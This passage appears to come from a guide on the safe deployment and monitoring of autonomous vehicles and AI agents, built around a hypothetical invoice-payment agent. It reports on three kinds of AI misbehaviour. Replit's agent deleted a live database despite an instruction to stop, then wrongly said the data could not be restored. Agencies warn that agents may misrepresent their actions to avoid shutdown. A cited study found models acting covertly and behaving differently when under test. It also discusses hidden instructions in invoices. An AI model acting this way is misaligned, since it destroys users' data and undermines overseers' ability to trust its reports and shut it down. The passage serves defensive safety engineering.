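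These figures understate the effect on emergency services. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that in at least one case, emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes before reaching a Waymo representative.

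Requesting remote help is a reasonable fallback when one car is uncertain how to proceed, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars uncertain at once. Suppose the remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute and receive 66, an overload of only 10%. The queue grows by six a minute, so after 55 minutes 330 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five and a half minutes to reach the front. With delays that long, the stopped cars cause a traffic jam.

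Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in these requests and a way to notify its cars that an area has lost power, so that they send fewer of them. Both measures address the cause of this backlog, but an operator should also test a fallback with the whole fleet using it at once, and give emergency services a phone line that someone answers. Waymo also had to plan the shutdown. It had its cars park and then brought them back to its depots in waves, to avoid adding to the congestion.

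In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith argues that the jams show why SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard that every fallback must meet. Without one, a company could count a car stopped in the middle of a junction as having reached its minimal risk condition. The standard would need exceptions, though, because staying in the middle of the road was right after the Cruise crash.

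### Work left half done

A stop can also leave software partway through a task. Suppose the payment tool marks an order as paid and then adds the payment to the queue. If it crashes between the two steps, the order looks paid but the supplier gets nothing. If it queues the payment first, a crash between the steps leaves the order looking open, and the agent may pay it again after a restart.

When both records are in one database, a *transaction* solves the problem, because the database saves both changes or neither. Repeated requests need a separate check, such as the earlier rule of refusing a second payment for the same supplier and invoice number. Engineers call an operation *idempotent* if running it several times has the same effect as running it once.

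No single transaction can cover both the company's database and the bank's. The usual solution is a *compensating transaction*, a new action that offsets an earlier one. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this approach in 1987. They split a long task into steps T₁ to Tₙ and gave each step Tᵢ a compensating step Cᵢ. If the task fails after step Tⱼ, the software runs Cⱼ, then Cⱼ₋₁, and so on back to C₁.

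| Step | Compensating step | What it may not repair |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: mark the order as paid | C₁: reopen the order | A manager has already used the wrong total in a report. |
| T₂: add the payment to the queue | C₂: cancel the payment | An honest supplier has to wait longer. |
| T₃: send the money | C₃: ask for it back, or deduct it from the next invoice | A fraudster keeps the money. |

The step that is hardest to reverse should come last, with the 24-hour hold just before it. Compensating steps can fail too, so the software should record each one and alert a clerk if it fails.

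### Backups the agent can't reach

A compensating action can't bring back deleted data. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he tried one anyway and it worked.

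The details come mainly from Lemkin's own posts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating development databases from live ones. That separation would address the cause, since an agent that writes code rarely needs permission to delete a customer's live data. The data could be recovered because Replit's platform had kept an earlier copy that survived the deletion. The case also shows why an operator shouldn't rely on the agent to say what is recoverable. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could restore in minutes.

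The invoice company should keep its backups under a separate account that the agent has no credentials for, and practise restoring them. Restoring a payment system can cause duplicate payments. Suppose the company makes a backup at midnight and the agent deletes the payment records at four on Tuesday afternoon. By then, the bank has sent the 315 payments that the agent scheduled between nine and four on Monday. The midnight backup still lists them as waiting, so the tool would send them all again, at a cost of up to €133,000. The check for duplicate invoices wouldn't help, because it relies on the same restored records. A clerk has to compare the queue with the bank's list before the tool sends anything.

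The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend being able to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. This stops a bad update from causing more mistakes, but the company still has to correct the payments the faulty version made.

### A stop that doesn't need the agent's cooperation

An agent stuck in a loop may never process a message telling it to stop. The agencies also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. Cancelling the agent's credentials works in both cases if the payment tool checks them with the service that issued them. If the tool checks only the expiry time on a 15-minute token, the agent could keep scheduling payments for another 15 minutes, up to the hourly cap of €40,000.

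Stopping an agent has to stop any other agents it has started. The agencies note that operators can't always see these sub-agents. Suppose a later version of the invoice agent starts three helpers, each with its own token. Cancelling the main agent's token leaves all three running. The agencies recommend recording who granted each permission to whom and giving every delegation an expiry time. The company can then cancel every token that came from the main agent, and any it misses will soon expire. A simpler option is to restrict the payment tool to clerks, although this also stops agents that are working properly.

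Some stops can be automatic. The agencies suggest rules that reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, the payment tool could suspend the agent after ten refused payments in an hour. This rule reacts faster than a clerk, but anyone wanting to disrupt the company could trigger it by sending ten bad invoices. The company should first test the limit on past records to see how often ordinary mistakes would trigger it.

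### Stopping the invoice agent

Suppose a clerk notices suspicious payments at two on a Tuesday afternoon and stops the agent. The queue contains everything scheduled since two on Monday, which is about 360 payments over eight working hours, worth up to €150,000. The company can release, cancel or hold them.

Holding is usually the best choice. Suppose 20 of the payments are due on Wednesday. EU rules entitle a business to at least €40 in compensation for a late payment, plus interest, so paying all 20 late could cost about €800, or roughly 0.5% of the money in the queue. If the company expects to lose more than that by releasing everything, holding is cheaper. The company can also avoid most of the €800, because a clerk can check the 20 urgent payments in an hour, at three minutes each. Cancelling the whole queue would mean scheduling every legitimate payment again.

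A longer stop costs much more. The agent normally handles 360 invoices a day, and the table assumes that two clerks replace it full-time. In the second arrangement, the agent still matches invoices to orders but can't schedule payments, an example of what the agencies call graceful degradation.

| Arrangement | Time per invoice | Invoices finished a day | Backlog after five days | Compensation if all of the backlog is late |
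|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent off | 5 minutes | 192 | 840 | €33,600 |
| Agent prepares, clerks release | 3 minutes | 320 | 200 | €8,000 |

The second arrangement suits a scheduling fault, such as one that causes duplicate payments. If the company suspects that hidden text has misled the agent, it should keep the agent off until it knows what happened. The compensation figures leave out the harm to small suppliers that need the money to pay wages, so clerks should process those suppliers' invoices first.

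The hold can cost money even when nothing goes wrong. If ten invoices a week arrive on their due date, a 24-hour wait makes all ten late, which could cost €400. A clerk could check these and release them early. The hold on a payment scheduled at four on Friday afternoon also ends at four on Saturday, when nobody is at work to cancel it. A hold of eight working hours instead of 24 hours would prevent this, although the supplier would then wait until Monday.

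Restarting also takes time. A backlog of 840 invoices is worth about €355,000. After normal payments, the hourly cap leaves roughly €21,000 an hour for the backlog, so the agent would need about 17 working hours to catch up. Raising the cap would shorten this but weaken a safeguard just after a failure. It would be safer for the clerks to keep working on the most overdue invoices until the backlog is gone.

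## What evidence justifies release and wider use?

Limits, access controls, approvals and stops can each pass their own tests and still leave gaps between them. Before the invoice agent pays real suppliers, somebody has to decide whether these controls together make the agent safe enough. A *safety case* gives the reasons for that decision in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Builders of other risky products already write safety cases. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, asks makers of infusion pumps for one, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018).

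A *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "no more than one payment in 2,000 is wrong". The *evidence* might be 600 past invoices that the agent processed without a mistake. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is easy to leave out because it seems obvious. In this example, it would have to explain why next month's invoices will resemble the 600 old ones, and why 600 is enough. (It isn't, as a calculation below shows.)

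The table sketches a safety case for the invoice agent, with invented evidence. The main claim is that the agent is acceptably safe to pay invoices of up to €2,000 to known suppliers. The supporting claims come from the earlier hazard analysis.

| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments are rare. | The test invoices resemble those that will arrive after launch. | No wrong payments in 600 past invoices |
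| Text in an invoice can't send money to an unlisted account. | The payment tool takes the account number from the supplier list, whatever the agent requests. | A programmer's inspection of the code, and 50 invoices with hidden instructions, none of which worked |
| A fault that affects many suppliers puts at most €80,000 at risk. | The tool caps payments at €40,000 an hour, and staff stop the agent within two hours. | Tests of the cap, and one drill that staff knew about in advance (weakest link) |
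| Honest suppliers get their money on time. | Any invoice the agent can't handle reaches a clerk before the due date. | Four weeks of trial records |

The drill is the weakest part of the evidence because staff who expect a fault will notice it sooner. If a real fault took four hours to stop, the exposure would double to €160,000. Khlaaf notes that a red-team exercise in cybersecurity tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack, whereas AI developers often use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs. The company has probed its model with 50 invoices but has hardly tested its staff. One afternoon, without warning the clerks, the company could switch off the bank connection, feed the agent invoices in a currency it misreads, and time how long the clerks take to stop it.

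### Standards for building the argument

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, covers the evaluation of autonomous products, mainly vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the product's whole life, including maintenance and foreseeable misuse. It lists topics the case has to address, and a builder who thinks one doesn't apply has to say why. An assessor independent of the development team then checks the case. The standard doesn't set a required number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

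This approach suits new technology because nobody yet knows which fixed tests to use, but two competent assessors could disagree about the same case.

The University of York has published methods for building such arguments. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers a single learned component, such as the part of a car that recognises pedestrians. The developer defines the component's role in the larger system and derives safety requirements for it, which might include a minimum detection rate for pedestrians at 50 metres. The developer then shows that the data and the training suit those requirements, verifies the trained model on data it hasn't seen, and checks the component again once it is part of the system.

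*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. The method has six stages and produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, which is a lot of documentation for one component.

York's SACE method covers the whole system. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as an eight-stage, iterative process for systems in complex but known design domains. The process derives safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment. A car needs SACE as well as a method for assessing its components, because a component that recognises every pedestrian doesn't help if the brakes receive its signal too late.

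AMLAS fits agents less well. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), it applies to offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before putting it to use. The invoice agent's language model learned from another firm's vast collection of text, so the company can't examine the training data. It can still write requirements and verify the model's results. AMLAS would fit better if the company trained a small model on its own labelled invoices to extract payment details.

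### Can a safety case mislead its own authors?

A team that writes a safety case usually wants to release the system, so it may collect only evidence that the system is safe. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* reports that researchers have criticized safety cases for this confirmation bias and for poorly expressing how uncertain the evidence is.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft already had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case was prepared on the assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for decades, and that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk.

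Defenders of safety cases can reply that bias affects every way of judging safety, and that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to challenge. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes a NASA report that calls an assurance case (a broader term that includes safety cases) the most suitable way to formalise arguments and evidence about increasingly autonomous systems. But not all regulators had adopted the idea by 2022, when the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention assurance cases.

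Independent review also helps, but it isn't enough on its own, since the Nimrod team had an independent adviser too. A reviewer also needs enough time, access to the evidence and the authority to refuse approval. Some safety engineers also write down *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. These stay in the document until somebody answers them. For the two-hour claim, a defeater might be that nobody watches the alerts at lunchtime. A clerk who would have to clean up after a failure has good reason to look for problems, so the invoice company could ask her to write the defeaters.

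### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose the agent pays a share p of invoices wrongly. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The earlier figures of about 7% after 40 clean tests and 6% after 50 come from the same calculation.

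| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong payments in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 120 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 10 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

After 600 clean trials, the agent may be perfect, but the company can't rule out an error rate of ten wrong payments in every 2,000. To support a claim of no more than one in 2,000, it needs 6,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, it needs about 9,500 trials in total.

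The trials also have to be independent and representative. If the 600 invoices come from 30 suppliers and the agent always handles a supplier's layout the same way, the company has in effect run 30 trials, and the bound rises to about 10%. If all 600 come from January, they are weak evidence of how the agent will perform in a busy December. If the builder adjusts the agent until it passes all 600, those invoices no longer give a fair estimate of the failure rate, and the company needs to test the agent on new ones.

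### Crash records of driverless cars

RAND, a US research organisation, used the same calculation in 2016. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to travel

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years.

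Ten years later, Waymo has almost driven that distance. Its *Safety Impact* page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. But RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The American average also includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five urban areas. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

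Less severe crashes are more common, so there is enough data to draw conclusions about them sooner. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the study's main results were 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes than with human drivers.

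Waymo's own researchers produced that study, so an outside check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Driverless-car companies had to report minor crashes that most people would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the reports of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They counted 22% as reportable or possibly reportable.

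By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The figure comes from 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study is still a preprint, the judgements are subjective, and the mileage data comes from Waymo. It also covers many of the same miles as Kusano and colleagues' study, so it tests their way of counting crashes more than it adds new data.

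Results by city matter for decisions about wider use. In Phoenix, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers', but in San Francisco it was only 35% lower. In Austin it was 4% higher, although the sample was small. A company with only the Phoenix data would have overestimated the reduction in crashes in San Francisco.

Insurance claims data don't depend on which crashes people report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to human drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, so old cars explain little of the difference.

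Empty vehicles explain more of the difference in injuries. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared more serious crashes of driverless and human-driven vehicles and found that 28% of the driverless crashes caused an injury, against 66% of the human-driven ones. The share was 44% for driverless vehicles with somebody inside, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deploys are 82% less frequent than for human drivers.

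Altogether, this is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver on the streets they use. It is weak evidence about other companies, which don't publish enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Crash rates also leave out other harms, such as the delay Waymo's cars caused to an ambulance during San Francisco's power cut.

Most of this evidence became available only after the cars were carrying passengers. Waymo therefore uses its safety case to decide whether a new version is ready for the road, and treats crash data as a later check on that case. Waymo also cites a RAND model in which releasing slightly safer cars early prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a strong argument if the cars are safer, but a company has to establish that first.

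### Why agents are harder to test

The rule of three assumes that failures occur at a steady rate. That is roughly true of a car on familiar streets, but an agent's failure rate can change suddenly.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing an agent with different tools, models, levels of autonomy and access, and with and without other agents present. They also suggest sampling several responses to the same prompt to see the full range of behaviour. If the agent misreads a particular invoice once in 20 runs, a single run will miss the problem 95% of the time. But running one invoice 20 times doesn't show how the agent handles other layouts, so the tests need to include different invoices too.

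Attackers also adapt, so even a perfect result against the company's 50 hidden instructions doesn't predict how many real attacks will succeed.

The model may change too. If the supplier replaces it, the 6,000 clean trials describe a system that no longer exists. Waymo combines software versions in its crash data, partly because splitting the miles would leave too few for statistics, but it evaluates each new version separately before release. (The next section covers which changes need new approval.)

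Some models behave differently when they are under test. The agencies warn that agents may do this but give no measurements. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. The rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often referred to the possibility of being in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

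The invoice company can make its tests more realistic by using real invoices and ordinary supplier names instead of "Test Supplier 1". It can't be sure that this removes every clue that the system is being tested.

Engineers justify confidence in ordinary software through rigorous design and checking as well as testing. Khlaaf explains that software failures aren't random, so engineers use more rigorous methods as the stakes rise. Nolte and colleagues describe this rigour as grounds for a strong prior belief that a system is safe, which tests then confirm or refute. Many of these methods don't work on a trained model, because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns. They do work on the payment tool, so the safety case should rely on the tool's fixed limits rather than the model's good behaviour wherever possible.

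### Releasing in stages

Since tests before launch leave so much uncertainty, the agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and reducing them after failures. The table shows a possible plan for the invoice agent, with hypothetical figures.

| Stage | What the agent does | When to move on | When to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Processes 6,000 past invoices and a set of attacks in a copy of the system | No wrong payments and no successful attacks | After any failure, the builder fixes the cause and starts again with new invoices. |
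| Shadow mode | Processes 1,800 live invoices a week for four weeks, while clerks make the actual payments | No wrong payment that the payment tool would have allowed | After any such payment, the agent returns to simulation. |
| Small live share | Pays 90 randomly chosen invoices a week for eight weeks, up to €4,000 an hour, and a clerk checks each payment before the money leaves | At most one wrong payment in 720, and a successful unannounced drill | After two wrong payments, the agent returns to shadow mode. |
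| Expansion | Pays a quarter of the invoices, then all of them | At most one wrong payment in 720 random checks at the quarter share | After two wrong payments in 720 random checks, the agent returns to the small live share. |

Simulation is better at showing that a system isn't ready than that it is. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, a driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. It estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the rate for human drivers. The module received perfect information about its surroundings, so the test excluded perception errors. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, it would be reason enough to keep the system off the road. But a low simulated crash rate would be much weaker evidence for release, because real drivers and sensors might behave differently.

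In *shadow mode*, the agent works on live invoices but can't affect anything. If it proposes no wrong payments in 7,200 invoices, the upper bound on its rate of wrong payments falls below one in 2,000. The clerks should decide before they see the agent's answer, and a second clerk should investigate every disagreement. If the clerk and the agent make the same mistake on an invoice, it will still go undetected. Shadow mode also can't show how the agent responds to the results of its own actions, such as a real payment timing out.

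The small live share tests this with little money at risk. If the agent pays out €4,000 an hour and stopping it takes two hours, the exposure is €8,000 instead of €80,000. Random selection matters because staff would otherwise tend to give the agent easy invoices. Checking 90 payments takes about four and a half hours a week.

The company shouldn't withdraw the agent after one wrong payment. If the true error rate is one in 2,000, the chance of at least one wrong payment in 720 is about 30%, but the chance of two or more is only about 5%. If the true rate is ten in 2,000, the chance of two or more is about 87%. The two-payment rule will therefore usually lead the company to withdraw an agent with the higher error rate, but rarely one with the lower rate. The company should still investigate a single wrong payment, and stop the agent at once if the investigation reveals a way round the payment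 tool's limits.

The company should write these criteria down before the first stage, because after months of work, a manager who hopes to expand the agent's use will be tempted to call the second wrong payment a special case. The company should also expand only one thing at a time. If it raises the agent's share of invoices and its €2,000 limit in the same week, it won't know which change caused a new error.

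Withdrawing autonomy should be easier than granting it. For example, the head of accounts could approve each expansion after reading the updated safety case, while any clerk could return the agent to shadow mode without asking for permission.

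## What should operators monitor, and which changes need new approval?

A clerk who can return the agent to shadow mode still needs a way to notice when it starts making mistakes. Tests before release can't provide this, because they cover only the agent and the invoices as they were then. The operator has to record what the agent does, monitor the records for signs of trouble and decide which changes need new tests.

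### What to record for each action

Suppose a supplier complains in June that the agent underpaid it in April. To find out why, the company needs a record like the hypothetical one below.

| Detail | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what asked | E-mail from supplier 118, received at 10:02 | Was the sender entitled to ask? |
| Information used | Invoice 2207, order 5531 and the supplier's record as it stood at 10:03 | Did the agent misread the invoice, or was the order wrong? |
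| Tool called | Schedule a payment of €400 | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Permission relied on | Token issued at 9:55, for known suppliers and up to €2,000 | Should the tool have allowed it? |
| Result | Accepted, then sent to the bank 24 hours later | Did the money leave? |
| Refusals | A request for €4,000, refused at 10:03 | What else did the agent try? |
| Versions | Model, instructions and tools in use | Did the error start with an update? |

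If the number of payment requests refused by the payment tool rises from one a week to 30, either the agent is misreading invoices or somebody is trying to manipulate it. Refusals are easy to leave out of monitoring because no payment goes through.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend logging which tools an agent used, what it retrieved and any change to its identity or privileges. They warn that an agent's long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive logs that make useful information hard to find. The invoice company could keep the short record above for years and the full text of the agent's work for 90 days.

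### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person's approval before any log is deleted. The payment tool and the software around the model should therefore write the logs. If the agent could edit them, hidden instructions in an invoice could make it pay a fraudster and then erase the record of the payment.

Somebody has to check the agent's summary of its own work, because a language model may produce a plausible list that includes a payment that never went through. The log of the system that received the request is better evidence, because the agent didn't write it. Each morning, the company could compare the agent's report with the payment tool's log and the bank's statement. A payment that appears only in the agent's report probably never happened. A payment on the bank's statement that isn't in the tool's log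 is much more serious, since it means somebody has found another way into the account.

The payments may be wrong even when all three lists match, as in the agencies' procurement scenario, so the company still needs to compare payments with deliveries every month.

### What practitioners find difficult

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the problems people face when monitoring deployed AI systems. NIST published it in March as AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and three online workshops from April and May 2025, which had 33 attendees from federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts and 157 people from a wider consortium. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' comments and passages from the papers into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the table are invented.

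| Category | What it covers | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of payments that are wrong |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Time-outs at the bank |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Seconds a clerk spends on each approval |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Invoices containing hidden instructions |
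| Compliance | Laws, standards and rules | Payments made after the legal deadline |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether small suppliers wait longer than large ones |

Attendees said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and asked how to set a baseline and how far a system may depart from it before somebody steps in. They also found it hard to detect *drift*, a gradual change in a system's data or performance, and to combine logs scattered across many systems. They commonly lacked *ground truth*, the correct answers against which to compare a system's output. In live use, these answers often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist.

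Suppliers tell the invoice company about some payment errors without being asked, but they are more likely to report underpayments than overpayments. A supplier who is owed €4,000 and receives €400 will complain within days, while one who is overpaid by the same amount may say nothing. A count of complaints would therefore miss many of the errors that cost the company money.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security a smaller one. Rao and colleagues suggest this could mean researchers have neglected human factors. An operator may find plenty of published advice on detecting attacks but little on detecting when a clerk has stopped reading what they are meant to check. The report is a good guide to what practitioners worry about, but it doesn't measure how often monitoring fails or recommend thresholds.

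### Signs of failure and signs of change

A failure signal shows that something has already gone wrong. A change signal shows only that conditions differ from those in the tests.

| Signal | Example | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The bank returns a payment, or a valid invoice passes its due date. | The agent used a wrong account or missed an invoice. |
| Change in inputs | Polish invoices rise from 1% to 8% of the total. | The company has a new group of suppliers. |
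| Change in behaviour | The agent makes nine tool requests per invoice instead of five. | A tool is failing, or the model has changed. |
| Change in use | Staff start sending expense claims to the agent's mailbox. | Nobody told them what the agent is for. |

Signals of change often come earlier than signals of harm, and they don't need ground truth. For example, software can count Polish invoices without knowing how much the company owes on any of them. But many changes are harmless, such as a busy December, and some harm, such as a small weekly fraud, involves no visible change, so the company needs both kinds of signal.

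Changes in use are the hardest to see, because they can happen outside the system. One workshop attendee mentioned staff who use AI services through personal accounts, for which their employer has no logs.

Responding to an alert can also distort later measurements. If clerks take over the difficult invoices, the agent's error rate falls even though the agent has not improved. The company should record which invoices the clerks took over, so that nobody treats the lower rate as a reason to expand the agent's use.

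### Where to set the alarm

Suppose the agent normally passes 5% of its invoices to a clerk, or 18 of the 360 it handles in a day. The daily count varies by chance, so an alert at 19 would go off almost every other day. The table compares two higher thresholds, assuming 250 working days a year and independent invoices. The last column shows what happens if a new invoice layout raises the true rate to 7.5%.

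| Alert when the daily number reaches | False alarms a year | Chance of an alert on a day when the rate is 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | About 6 | 53% |
| 31 | Fewer than 1 | 24% |

Six false alarms a year are worth accepting to notice a problem within about two days on average instead of four. But if the company sets 20 independent signals this way, it gets about 120 false alarms a year, or one every two working days. Checking them takes 60 hours a year at half an hour each, and clerks who have found nothing wrong 50 times will probably pay less attention to the next alert.

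The threshold should therefore depend on how bad it would be to miss the problem. One unexplained payment on the bank's statement is enough to justify an alert, since an investigation costs half an hour and the alternative may be an emptied account. A slight rise in unusual layouts can wait for a weekly review. Each alert also needs a named person and a first step. (The next section covers what to do once an alarm proves real.)

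If the company recalculates the baseline every month, a rate that rises by 10% each month may never trigger an alert, even though it roughly triples in a year. Comparing each month with the release tests as well would reveal the trend.

### How much does a random sample find?

Suppose 0.5% of the agent's payments are wrong, which is nine a week, and staff check 100 completed payments at random. If they recognise every wrong payment they see, the chance of finding at least one is

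1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39%.

| Payments checked | Chance of finding at least one wrong payment | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 78% | 15 hours |
| 600 | 95% | 30 hours |

A sample of 100 payments will most likely contain no errors, even though nine payments went wrong that week. If staff check 100 a week, they need six weeks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and by then the agent has made about 54 wrong payments.

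Random checks do much worse against a single fraud. If one of the 1,800 weekly payments goes to a fraudster who takes €400 each week, each week's sample of 100 has only a 5.6% chance of including it. On average, the fraud would run for 18 weeks and cost €7,200 before anyone found it.

Targeted checks can help staff find a false payment much sooner. Staff could look at payments with no delivery record, repeated payments of the same amount to one supplier, and amounts just below the €2,000 limit. If these rules select 50 payments a week and include the false one 60% of the time, staff would find it in less than two weeks on average, with half the work.

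The company should report the two sets of results separately. If five of the 50 targeted payments are wrong, that 10% error rate doesn't apply to the other 1,750. A combined error rate would also jump whenever the company improved its targeting rules. Only the random sample can show whether the agent is getting worse overall.

### Changes that undo earlier tests

A new model version may read invoices better but be easier to mislead with hidden text. A new tool gives the agent actions that the hazard analysis did not cover. A small change to the instructions, such as "give priority to urgent requests", could help a fraudster who marks every invoice as urgent. Wider permissions raise the amount at risk, and a new group of users brings requests that nobody has tested.

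Some changes happen without the operator choosing them. One attendee at NIST's workshops said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features against policy before they go live. The company should ask its supplier for a fixed model version and notice of any replacement. It could also run the same 200 old invoices through the agent every Monday. Different answers would suggest that something had changed, but the test could miss changes that don't affect those invoices.

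An agent with memory also changes its own behavior without any new software. If it stores a note that one supplier always bills in two parts, it will treat that supplier's next invoice differently. The company could allow notes about invoice layouts and forbid notes about bank accounts, amounts or approvals.

Rao and colleagues list what should trigger a re-evaluation as an open question. Requiring full approval for every change would be safe in theory, but if correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions took 6,000 trials and four weeks in shadow mode, staff would put off useful fixes or make them without telling anyone.

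### Approval in advance for medical devices

US medical-device law offers a way around this problem. A device's maker must normally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress removed this requirement for changes that follow a *predetermined change control plan* that the FDA has already approved. The device must also be safe and effective without any of the planned changes.

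The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain: a description of a limited number of specific changes, a protocol for making and testing them with pass marks set in advance, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The guidance is non-binding, and the current version (2025) keeps these three parts.

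One hypothetical example in the 2024 guidance is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient's condition becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the retrained model must produce significantly fewer false alarms and keep its *sensitivity*, the share of real emergencies it detects, within a set margin of the original device's.

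In the first scenario, the retrained model meets both conditions. The maker updates the labelling, tells users and records the change, but doesn't need a new submission. In the second, the retrained model predicts instability before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this. The plan didn't cover prediction or how to test it, so the maker needs a new submission even though the device seems to have improved.

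The FDA recommends testing each new version of a device against both the original and the version it replaces. The comparison with the original prevents small losses from adding up. If each update were tested only against the previous version and could lose one percentage point of sensitivity, ten updates could lower a device's sensitivity from 95% to 85%.

A change that misses its pass mark doesn't go ahead unless the maker finds that the cause lay outside the plan and repeats the test. A maker that departs from its plan will probably have to make a new submission, and the regulator can seek seizure of the device or an injunction. According to Healthcare Dive, the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main review routes. This shows that regulators can work with advance approval, but not that devices updated this way are safer.

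### A change plan for the invoice agent

The invoice company could adopt the same structure, with hypothetical conditions.

| Change | What it can invalidate | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the text-extraction tool | Tests of how well the agent reads invoices | In advance, if the agent makes no wrong payment in a simulation with 600 recent invoices |
| Small change to the instructions | Tests of any case that the wording affects | In advance, on the same condition, and if none of 50 hidden instructions works |
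| New model version | Almost every test of the agent, but not of the payment tool's fixed limits | In advance for simulation and shadow mode only. The head of accounts decides on live use. |
| Additional tool | The hazard analysis | New approval |
| Higher payment limit | The estimate of money at risk | New approval |
| New group of users | Tests of requests and access rules | New approval |

A system with an error rate of 0.5% could still complete 600 trials without an error, so staff should check more payments than usual in the weeks after a change. They should also confirm that the alerts and the stop mechanism still work, and know how to restore the previous version.

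The medical-device approach doesn't fit the invoice company perfectly. A device maker retrains its own model and can describe the change, but the invoice company rents its model and may learn only that a new version exists. Its plan can therefore specify the tests but not the modification. It also has no regulator to approve the plan, so someone outside the project, such as an internal auditor, should approve it.

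### Retiring the agent

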